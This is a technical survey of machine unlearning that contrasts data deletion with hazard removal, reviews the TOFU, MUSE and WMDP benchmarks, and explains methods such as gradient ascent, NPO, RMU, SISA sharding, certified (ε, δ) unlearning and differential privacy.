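# Proof of data deletion and resistance to knowledge recovery as tests of machine unlearning

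## What data deletion and hazard removal each ask of a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove certain data or knowledge from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work was a response to privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Copyright disputes led to similar requests for books and articles. More recently, researchers have also used the term for removing dangerous knowledge from language models, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

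Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that turn an input into an output. It adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's predictions fit a collection of examples. Afterwards, no particular weight belongs to a particular example, so an engineer can't delete an example the way they would delete a row from a database. The sure way to remove an example is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which usually costs too much for a large language model.

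Let D be all the training data and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. The forget set S is the part of D that a deletion request or an unlearning procedure names, and the retain set, D∖S, is everything else. The retrained reference, A(D∖S), is the model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), A(D∖S) is strictly a distribution of possible models. Formal definitions of deletion compare distributions, and two numbers, epsilon and delta, set how close the distributions must be.

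A patient might want one medical record removed from a model, a novelist might want one novel removed, and a developer might want a body of dangerous biology removed. The record is a single document. The novel is also a single text, but the training data probably includes reviews, quotations and fan pages about it. The dangerous biology has no clear edges, because it is spread across research papers, textbooks and forum posts and mixed with biology that doctors need.

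### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that people use "unlearning" for two different problems. They start from statistical learning theory, which distinguishes training, or lowering a model's error on a finite set of examples, from learning, or lowering its error on the whole distribution the examples came from, including cases that were never in the data. They use "untraining" for reversing training, which means removing only the effect of having trained on a given set of examples, S. Unlearning reverses learning, so S is only a sample of a concept or behaviour, and the method has to generalise from it to the rest.

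The ideal model for untraining is the retrained reference, A(D∖S). The ideal for unlearning is A(D∖S-full), where S-full contains every training example that expresses the concept, including those in S. This model never trained on any instance of the concept.

Their illustration uses a training set of simple shapes, colored white if the model predicts them correctly and black if it does not. The original model gets every shape right. The forget set holds two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the star turns black because few other stars remain, but the two circles stay white because a model can learn about circles from the many that remain. After perfect unlearning, every circle and star turns black, including those outside the forget set, while the other shapes stay white.

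What decides whether a shape survives its own deletion is influence. The self-influence of an example, which Vitaly Feldman defined in 2020 as a memorisation score, is a difference between two probabilities:

self-influence of i = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] for f from A(D) − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] for f from A(D∖{i})

Here xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is its label in the data, and f is a model that the training procedure might produce. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model trained on it may well answer "chair", but a model trained without it will not, so the photograph's self-influence is high. Cross-influence is the same subtraction with the prediction made on a different example, j. It measures how much having i in the training data changes the model's answer about j.

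Suppose a model states a patient's diagnosis correctly 90 per cent of the time if the patient's record was in its training data and 5 per cent of the time if it was not. The record's self-influence is then 0.85. If ten thousand documents repeat a textbook fact about influenza, the model might state that fact correctly 99 per cent of the time with or without any one of them, so each document's self-influence would be zero.

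Triantafillou and colleagues derive three outcomes for a correct untraining procedure. If S has low self-influence and low cross-influence, the model should not change. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model should lose S and keep everything else. If both are high, the model should get worse on S and on other examples. A model trained with differential privacy, which caps how much any single example can affect the result, is the extreme case of no change. Untraining one example from such a model takes no work, but unlearning a concept from it could take a great deal.

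A model that has correctly unlearned S may still answer questions about S, and sometimes it should. If the retrained reference gets an answer right by generalising from the retain set, a faithful copy of it will too. Deletion only has to remove the extra knowledge that came from S. Treating a correct answer as proof of failed deletion confuses data deletion with hazard removal.

The confusion causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who found that algorithms designed to work from a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when given only part of it. The algorithms untrained the examples they were given, so the rest of the corruption stayed in the model.

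The two goals coincide when S contains every example of the concept. The patient's record comes close to meeting this condition. If it occurs once and nothing else in the data concerns the patient, S and S-full are the same document. The goals differ for the novel because S is its text, while S-full also includes the fan pages. For the biology, probably no one could write down S-full. Developers who start from somebody else's pretrained model often cannot see the training data, and the texts they use as a forget set may never have been in it. Triantafillou and colleagues accept this limitation and restrict their definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined subset gives a meaningful reference. This excludes general abilities such as detecting edges in images.

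Even a perfect list might not be enough. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may rebuild a hazardous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. If that is right, A(D∖S-full) could itself be dangerous, and a method that matched it exactly would meet the definition without making anyone safer.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat requests to forget harmful knowledge as questions of policy. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether that means only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry, and no dataset determines the answer. They therefore propose reserving "machine unlearning" for deletion of a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that problem untraining, so two proposals from the same year use "unlearning"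 for different problems. Plainer names avoid the clash. Data deletion means removing the influence that specific training examples had on a model. Hazard removal means removing a whole body of dangerous knowledge or a capability, whichever examples taught it and whether or not anyone can list them.

### Removing information and suppressing it

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) draws a separate distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Removal means that the targeted data no longer affects the weights. Retraining without that data achieves this, as do training schemes that limit how much retraining a deletion requires. Some methods that need less computation come with a proof of approximate removal. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, either through further training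 or through a filter that blocks some answers and leaves the model unchanged.

Neither data deletion nor hazard removal guarantees the other. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the model retains whatever it memorised. Conversely, Cooper and colleagues note that a model retrained without any of the documents containing a phone number may still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a model retrained without one person's data may have trained on people who resemble that person, and a user who supplies the person's address and demographics in the prompt may get a correct guess about an illness.

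The example of Spiderman shows how hard it is to choose what to delete. Removing every copyrighted picture of the character still leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. Retraining, often called the gold standard of unlearning, is only as effective as the choice of what to leave out.

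Suppression cannot satisfy a demand for data deletion, because the examples still influence the model. Whether it is enough for hazard removal depends on what the adversary can access. A filter may be enough for a model that people use only through a company's website, but it does almost nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

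### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP contain

Three benchmarks recur in work on language models, and they test for different things. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tune a model (train it a little further) on all 200, then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. This is meant to represent the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Because the authors are fictitious, the original pretraining data contained nothing about them, so a retrained reference can be made with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the authors who are to stay.

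The comparison uses the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, this is the average probability the model gives to several false answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the reference model, and its p-value is the "forget quality" score. A value above 0.05 counts as success, although it means only that the test found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

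TOFU is designed as a deletion test, with a defined forget set and a retrained reference model. But its forget set contains everything there is to know about the fictitious authors in it, so S and S-full are the same. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a method could generalise from a few samples of a topic to the rest of it, which hazard removal requires.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. One corpus consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, split at random into articles to forget, articles to keep and articles that the model never sees. In the other, the Harry Potter novels are the forget set and pages from a fan wiki about them are the retain set. Three of the six criteria are for the owner of the data, who wants no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content and no sign that the text was in the training data. The other three are for the company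 running the model, which wants it to stay useful and to handle large deletions and successive requests.

MUSE tests the third of the owner's wishes with membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data, and compares the result with that of a retrained model. Its knowledge criterion scores how closely the model's answers about the novels overlap with the correct ones, and lower is better. But a model trained only on the fan wiki should be able to answer some of those questions, so pushing the score towards zero can make a model less like the retrained one. MUSE therefore combines a deletion test with a requirement that is not part of deletion, properly understood.

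WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice exam on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and has no forget set in the usual sense. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions; another version of the paper, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), counts 4,157. Publishing dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so specialists wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues checked this substitution on 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

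Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25 per cent. The aim is to lower a model's score towards that figure while keeping its results on general tests steady. The score doesn't depend on comparison with a retrained model. According to the benchmark's paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

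### Four ways to alter a trained model

The most common methods are post-hoc, meaning that they train the finished model A(D) a little further. Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model being altered assigns to the text y after the prompt x, and p₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigned to it.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training takes small steps that make each example more probable; gradient ascent takes steps that make the forget set less probable. In effect it minimises

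L = average over S of log p(y|x)

This is meant to undo the effect of training on S. But the logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss falls toward minus infinity as p approaches zero, and the updates to the weights do not shrink once an example is improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their TOFU experiments, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

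Gradient difference makes the forget set less probable and the retain set more probable at the same time:

L = average over S of log p(y|x) − average over the retain set of log p(y|x)

Maini and colleagues draw one retained example for every forgotten one, so the compute required grows with the size of the deletion rather than the size of the training data. The added loss term on the retained examples helps keep the model fluent, but the term for the forget set S can still decrease without limit.

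Negative preference optimization, or NPO, also lowers the probability of the forget set, and eases off as it succeeds. It adapts a method for tuning models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected ones:

L = (2/β) × average over S of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Zhang and colleagues show that each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). The weight starts at 1, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards zero as p falls. The constant β sets how quickly it shrinks. For a simple logistic model, they prove that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

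How quickly the weight falls depends heavily on β. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, if each token (a word fragment that language models process) in a ten-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the whole answer becomes ten billion times less likely, but the weight is still about 0.18. NPO with a retain term nevertheless did much better than gradient ascent on TOFU. When the task was to forget 20 of the 200 authors, it was the only method Zhang and colleagues tried that both passed the 0.05 threshold and kept most of the model's usefulness.

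Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles what the network computes internally when it reads hazardous text and holds steady what it computes on other text. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. Let h(t) be the activations, the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces at token t, and h₀(t) the same list in the original model. Then

L = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over harmless text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

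The vector u is a fixed random direction, c is a scaling constant, and α sets how much the harmless text counts. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless target, so later layers can extract little useful information from them. In practice, updating three layers is enough. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) summarises a variant called adaptive RMU, which sets the size of the target based on the size of the original activations.

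Li and colleagues kept the exam questions out of training and, for biology, used research papers from which the questions had come. They describe the aim as removing a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge using limited samples, which is hazard removal. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the biosecurity score fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. The damage was less selective than the averages suggest, since performance on MMLU's virology questions also dropped sharply.

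None of the four losses includes the retrained reference. Yoon and colleagues accordingly class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU as obfuscation of the model's internal states. A model trained on no virology would presumably process a virology paper like any other unfamiliar text, whereas RMU deliberately disrupts the model's activations. A deletion test may detect this difference even when the exam score is what the developer wanted.

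*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which reports an exact deletion procedure for language models with billions of weights, treats exact deletion and behavioural goals as answers to "different questions". The two questions compare as follows:

| | Data deletion | Hazard removal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The influence of the examples in S | A body of knowledge or a capability, whichever examples taught it |
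| Reference | The retrained reference, A(D∖S) | In principle A(D∖S-full); in practice, near-chance scores on hazardous questions with general ability intact |
| Adversary | Someone trying to find out whether S was in the training data, or to recover its contents | Someone trying to draw the knowledge out with prompts, or to restore it by further training |
| Evidence | Proof or measurement of closeness to the retrained reference, or a record of how the model came about | Determined attempts at extraction and restoration, and what they cost |
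| Who must be convinced | The person or rights holder who asked, and a regulator or court | The developer deciding whether to release the model, and the public bodies that assess its dangers |

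## Guarantees that a model matches one retrained without the data

Some methods pass a deletion test by construction because their output provably matches or approximates the retrained reference. In exact unlearning, the output has the same distribution as the retrained reference, while in certified unlearning the two distributions are provably close. Retraining from scratch is already exact, so any other method is useful only if it takes less compute.

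### Sharded training

The best-known exact method short of full retraining is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed it to meet a strict definition: training on an example and then unlearning it must give the same distribution of models as never training on it. Nobody can check this by inspecting the weights, because training involves chance and runs on different data can end in the same weights. The evidence therefore has to come from the training procedure, which the developer sets up in advance:

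1. Split the data at random into equal shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices. Train on the first slice, save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), train on the first two slices, save again, and so on.
4. To make a prediction, run every model and take the most common answer.

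To delete an example, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before that slice was added, and resumes training without the example. That checkpoint and the other shards' models were never trained on the example, so they don't need to change. The voting rule must not depend on training data, or it would need retraining too. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that sharding works for any kind of model, but slicing works only for models that learn incrementally. A decision tree, for instance, has to be rebuilt from the beginning.

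Bourtoule and colleagues measure cost by the number of examples to retrain on, having checked that training time grows in proportion to it. With s shards, one deletion costs about 1/s of a full retraining. If the developer collects k requests and handles them together, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/s)^k, so

expected share of shards to retrain = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^k

With ten shards, the share rises quickly:

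| Random deletions handled together | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves computation only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard, which here means 30 in total. Handling requests one at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since each deletion takes a tenth of the computation of a full retraining, so ten deletions take as much as one full retraining. Slicing saves less than sharding. Even with a very large number of slices, a single deletion takes on average two thirds of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard.

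They considered this range wide enough because people rarely ask for deletion, about once per million records by their estimate from Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. But the limit depends on the number of requests, regardless of the dataset's size. At one request per million records, a collection of 1.3 million images would receive one or two requests, while a corpus of a billion documents would receive a thousand, enough to affect each of the ten shards many times.

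Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but makes each model less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, on two simple tasks, predicting shoppers' behaviour and reading house numbers. Unlearning was 4.63 times faster than retraining for 8 requests on the shopping task and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on the house-number task, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of image, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each shard held too few examples of each category.

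Starting every shard's model from one already trained on public images closed most of the accuracy gap. With ten shards on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset with a hundred categories, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. However, the guarantee then doesn't cover the public images. For a language model, the same approach would leave most of its knowledge outside the guarantee, because that knowledge comes from pretraining.

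SISA is a poor fit for a single large language model for other reasons too. Ten models each trained on a tenth of the text would be weaker than one trained on all of it, and the developer would have to run all ten to produce each token. Voting can also suppress rare knowledge, because a fact that appears in one document reaches only one model, and the other nine can outvote it. Modular language models are designed to keep the data isolated without voting.

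SISA's exactness also requires that deletion requests not depend on the models the developer has published, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains. In practice they might, since a person could see what a model predicts about them and then ask for deletion. The paper proposes drawing each shard independently of the others, which gives deletion guarantees for these requests as well.

### What an observer learns from both models

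Exact unlearning limits what someone can learn from the new model, but it doesn't protect against someone who can also compare it with the old one, perhaps because they downloaded an earlier release or saved its answers. In the earlier example of the patient, deleting the record lowers the chance that the model states the diagnosis correctly from 90 per cent to 5. The new model alone reveals little, but someone who puts the question to both models will notice the drop. They can infer that the record was in the training data and that somebody had it removed, so the deletion request itself exposes the patient.

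Min Chen and colleagues turned this idea into an attack in 2021. The attacker runs a candidate example through both models, measures how far the outputs differ, and trains a classifier to recognise the differences that deletion causes. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, tried a version of it on a network that labels photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They retrained the network from scratch without a few of the celebrities, then tested whether an attacker could tell photographs of the removed celebrities from photographs of people who had never been in the data. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 with the retrained model alone and 0.81 with both models.

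Some of that 0.81 may be unrelated to deletion. Mu and Klabjan warn that these attacks also detect differences between the deleted people and the comparison group, especially when the model is very accurate. On hospital records, where their model was much less accurate, the attacker scored 0.51 with or without the old model. Even so, Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, cautions that naive deletion can sometimes harm privacy, citing Chen and colleagues among others.

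Adding random noise to both models makes it harder for an attacker to compare them. In the celebrity experiment, a small amount of noise in the weights lowered the two-model attack's score to between 0.68 and 0.77 against Mu and Klabjan's own method. It also lowered the network's score on its real task from 0.98 to about 0.95.

### The epsilon-delta definition

Certified unlearning replaces "the same distribution" with "nearly the same distribution". Let U be the unlearning procedure, which receives the original model A(D), the data D and the forget set S. Let R be a reference procedure that receives only the retain set. U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set O of possible models,

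Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(D∖S) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[R(D∖S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), D, S) ∈ O] + δ

For any set of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability that the reference procedure does, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two procedures exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

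Suppose ε = 1, so that e^ε is about 2.72, and δ = 0.00001. Let O be the set of models that state the patient's diagnosis. If the reference procedure produces a model in O 5 per cent of the time, the upper line allows unlearning to produce one at most 13.6 per cent of the time. The lower line limits the opposite fault, forgetting too much. If 30 per cent of retrained models would answer some question correctly by generalising from other data, at least 11 per cent of unlearned models must answer it correctly too.

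Epsilon also limits what an observer can infer. Leaving δ aside, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model has unlearned the record and that it never had the record. At ε = 0.1, no examination of the model can make them more than about 52 per cent sure of either. The limit rises to 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.995 per cent at ε = 10, where it gives almost no protection. Because O can be any set of models, the limit applies to every possible test of the weights. But it covers only the new model, so even a perfect certificate does not protect against comparing the models before and after unlearning.

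The reference R can be chosen in different ways. Chuan Guo and colleagues compared the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the output of the paper's own unlearning procedure when run on the retrained model with nothing to delete. If that procedure damages every model it is applied to, it damages the reference too, so a certificate is not evidence that the model still works. In an extreme case described by Mu and Klabjan, training and unlearning both return random weights drawn from the same normal distribution, and the certificate is perfect even though the model is useless.

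### One Newton step for convex losses

The oldest certified methods apply to models such as logistic regression, whose loss is convex. The loss measures a model's error at each setting of the weights. With regularisation (a penalty on large weights), it forms a bowl with a single lowest point, which training finds. Deleting examples changes the bowl's shape slightly and moves the lowest point. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature at the old point to estimate where the new one is.

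Suppose the developer deletes m of n examples. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, write the step as

new weights = w + (m / (n − m)) × H⁻¹ × g

where w is the original weights, g is the average slope of the loss on the forget set at w, and H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the loss on the retain set. The step needs only the forget set's slope because the slope on all the data is zero at the bottom of the bowl. The slopes of the forget set and the retain set must therefore cancel.

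The update can be checked on a model with one weight that predicts the same number for everybody. If training minimises half the squared error, the best weight is the average of the data. Suppose a hundred values average 50, and the developer deletes one value of 149. The slope of the loss on that value is 50 − 149 = −99. Each value has a curvature of 1, so the remaining values have a total curvature of 99. The new weight is 50 + (1/99) × (−99) = 49, which is exactly the average of the remaining 99 values.

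For squared error the bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so the step lands in the right place. For other losses the curvature changes along the way and the step misses by a little. The miss could still carry information about the deleted examples, so the method hides it with noise. If a proof shows that the miss is at most Δ, the developer adds to every weight a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation

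σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. When the original data are available, the bound in Basaran and colleagues' paper grows with the square of the deleted fraction, so deleting 1 per cent of the data needs a hundred times as much noise as deleting 0.1 per cent.

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss before training to mask the error that remains after the Newton step. Ayush Sekhari and colleagues (2021) instead add noise to the weights afterwards, and their procedure uses stored statistics such as the Hessian, so it doesn't have to reread all the data. When the original dataset is gone, Basaran and colleagues estimate the Hessian from a substitute. They add more noise the more the two datasets differ, although in practice they can only estimate that difference.

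The proofs assume that the loss is convex and that there are limits on how steep it is and how quickly its slope and curvature change. The practical difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that would be 10^18 entries. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the running time of Sekhari and colleagues' procedure grows at least as fast as the number of examples times the square of the number of weights.

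### Noise and rewinding for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many local minima, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. A Newton step from the old weights therefore may not land near the weights that retraining would have produced. Methods for neural networks have to control the distance to the retrained model in other ways.

Koloskova and colleagues do it by noisy fine-tuning. Their main version has four steps:

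1. Shrink the original weights, if necessary, until their overall length (the root of the sum of their squares) is at most C₀.
2. Take a training step on the retain set, having clipped the gradient (the direction and size of the update) to length at most C₁.
3. Add random noise to every weight, and repeat for T steps.
4. Once the noise is enough for the certificate, continue with ordinary training on the retain set.

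Imagine running the procedure twice, once from the original model and once from the retrained one. The first step limits how far apart the runs can start, and clipping limits how much each update can separate them. The noise then makes it progressively harder to tell which run is which. Ordinary training on the retain set can't undo this, because it brings in nothing from the forget set. The variance of the noise that the proof requires at each step is

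σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Spreading the work over more steps at first reduces the noise that each one needs. Beyond T = C₀/(γC₁), further steps increase it.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss and works for any way of training the original model. The experiments used two small networks, one with about 4,000 weights and the other with about 20,000. The forget set was a random tenth of the data, and the certificate was ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, noisy fine-tuning took 10 passes through the data to reach 40 per cent accuracy, while retraining took 18. The advantage was smaller at 50 per cent accuracy, a modest score on this task, which took 23 passes with fine-tuning and 30 with retraining. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) attacked a variant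 that clips the weights at every step and found no leakage.

Koloskova and colleagues also tried a larger network, ResNet-18, but kept most of it frozen, training and unlearning only three new layers on top of features learned from public images. The certificate covers the whole network only because the frozen part never saw the private data. The method saved little over retraining in this test. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent accuracy, while retraining took 34.

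Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete uses the history of the training run. The developer trains for T steps and keeps a checkpoint from K steps before the end. To delete S, the developer returns to the checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retain set alone, and adds noise to the final weights. A SISA checkpoint dates from before the deleted example arrived, whereas this one has already learned from S, and the noise has to cover what remains. For m deletions out of n examples, its standard deviation is

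σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

G bounds the size of the gradient, L bounds how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change, and h(K) falls to zero as the rewinding approaches the start of training. If the method rewinds all the way to the start, it is the same as retraining and adds no noise.

The proof assumes that G and L exist and that each training step uses all the data at a constant step size. Modern networks break these conditions. To come closer to meeting them, Mu and Klabjan used smoother activation functions, left out a standard component called batch normalisation, and trained on very large batches. They also had to estimate G and L from samples, which they acknowledge makes the level of certification imprecise.

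Mu and Klabjan's networks had 136,000 weights, for predicting long hospital stays, and 11 million, for the celebrity photographs. Rewinding 19 per cent of the celebrity run took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training. The noise required for a strong certificate was a bigger obstacle. They report that every certified method they tested was reasonably accurate only at very high values of ε, where ε can be used to rank methods but has no specific theoretical meaning.

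One competing method, from *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024), computes a correction for each training example during training, so that deletion later takes almost no time. In Mu and Klabjan's celebrity experiment, this preparation took more than four days. Storing a correction for every example was also impractical, so they computed corrections only for the examples they already planned to delete.

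### Certificates that ignore how the model was trained

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied noisy fine-tuning to a larger network, ViT-Tiny. This is still a small image model, built on the same transformer design as language models. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

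The size of the network is part of the explanation. If each of d weights receives noise of standard deviation σ, the total displacement is about σ√d. At the same σ, noise moves a network with a billion weights more than 200 times as far as one with 20,000, while clipping caps the useful part of each update at a fixed length. Dolgova and Stich show that the existing proof can't certify noisy fine-tuning with noise below a certain level, however many steps the fine-tuning takes. They add that a different proof or algorithm might need less noise.

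A further problem comes from what these certificates promise. A post-hoc procedure that comes with a certificate for any training algorithm can use no knowledge of how the model came about. Gunn proves that such a procedure can't do better than retraining. The proof is short. Take any training algorithm A and an example x that isn't in D. Define a new algorithm B that behaves exactly like A unless x is in its data, in which case it returns a blank model with every weight at zero. B is a silly algorithm, but a certificate for every algorithm has to cover it. Now compare two requests:

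- B trains on D, and the developer deletes S. Unlearning starts from the fully trained model A(D).
- B trains on D together with x, and the developer deletes S together with x. Unlearning starts from the blank model.

Both requests leave the same data, D∖S, so the certificate requires both results to be close to the same reference, and therefore to each other. Unlearning that starts from the trained model must then give nearly the same results as unlearning that starts from nothing. If the first quickly gives an accurate model, the second would too, which would make it a fast way to retrain.

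How much this rules out depends on ε. The comparison uses the certificate twice, so the two results can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε), which is about 7.4 at ε = 1. If unlearning from the trained model misses a target accuracy 1 per cent of the time, unlearning from the blank model misses it at most about 7 per cent of the time. At ε = 5 the factor is about 22,000, so the bound rules nothing out. The limit therefore applies to strong certificates, which are the most useful ones.

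Dolgova and Stich make a similar argument about noisy fine-tuning, where the developer fixes the number of steps without looking at the starting model. The argument casts doubt on the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured at ε = 1. If their certificate holds, running the same steps on an untrained model should work about as well, and the savings would come from a better retraining procedure. Gunn describes methods of this kind as "re-training in disguise" wherever their proofs apply, and notes that they have no proof of accuracy.

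The solution is to use information about the training run, as SISA and rewind-to-delete do. Dolgova and Stich use the distance between the original model and the retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues' proof allows for any two starting points within C₀ of zero, which can be up to 2C₀ apart. Two training runs with the same random choices, one with S and one without, usually end much closer together, so calibrating to the distance between them requires less noise. Dolgova and Stich also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so each step disturbs less of the network.

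With both changes, they deleted one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories in 0.85 minutes and kept 83.4 per cent accuracy. Retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1 per cent. But their certificate holds only if the distance is no larger than they estimated from ten pairs of training runs. Ten pairs are too few to show that the distance exceeds the estimate as rarely as δ = 0.00001 suggests. If the estimate later proves too low, the developer can calculate a weaker ε for the same model without repeating the unlearning. For a large language model, even one pair would require two full training runs, while retraining takes only one.

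### Differential privacy as deletion in advance

Differential privacy adds the noise during the original training, usually at every step, after clipping the gradient from each example. The definition of differential privacy uses the same two inequalities, applied to a model trained on D and a model trained on D without one record. The developer can therefore leave the model unchanged when deleting one record. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) restates a theorem of Sekhari and colleagues in which the removal procedure returns the model it received. An observer who compares the models from before and after the deletion also learns nothing, because they are the same model.

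Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a way to delete a record because the record still has a small influence on the model. Only ε = 0 would remove that influence, and then the model could learn nothing from anyone's data. They require no influence at all, whereas the certified definition accepts influence too small to detect reliably, so their objection also applies to every certificate with ε above zero.

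The guarantee also weakens as deletions accumulate. Koloskova and colleagues give the standard rule: if a model is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for k records the numbers become kε and k × e^(kε) × δ. Starting from a strict ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the result is:

| Records deleted | Epsilon | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00027 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | above 1, so no guarantee |

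A "record" is one training example. A patient whose details appear in 50 documents counts as 50 records, and a hazardous subject could cover many thousands. Protecting larger groups requires more noise from the start, and the variance of that noise grows at least as fast as the square of the group size, k. Koloskova and colleagues tested this with a forget set on CIFAR-100. The differentially private model never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy in 50 passes, even at a very loose ε = 50, while their method reached 60 per cent at ε = 1.

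Sekhari and colleagues introduced deletion capacity to measure this trade-off. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* describes it as the largest number of examples that a certified method can delete while keeping the model's expected error on new data within a set limit. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) works out the capacity that differential privacy alone can achieve, which falls as the number of weights grows. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* proves that a method designed for deletion can avoid this fall, and confirms the difference on a simple regression task. Differential privacy therefore suits a few scattered requests, while purpose-built deletion becomes more advantageous as the model and the request get larger.

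### The largest models with a certificate

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an (ε, δ) certificate for deleting data from a billion-parameter language model after training. Mu and Klabjan's 11-million-weight network is about a hundredth of that size, and Dolgova and Stich's 2026 experiments also use small image models. The exact procedure in *Unlearning at Scale* reaches the billion-parameter scale, but it relies on records of the training run and gives no (ε, δ) certificate.

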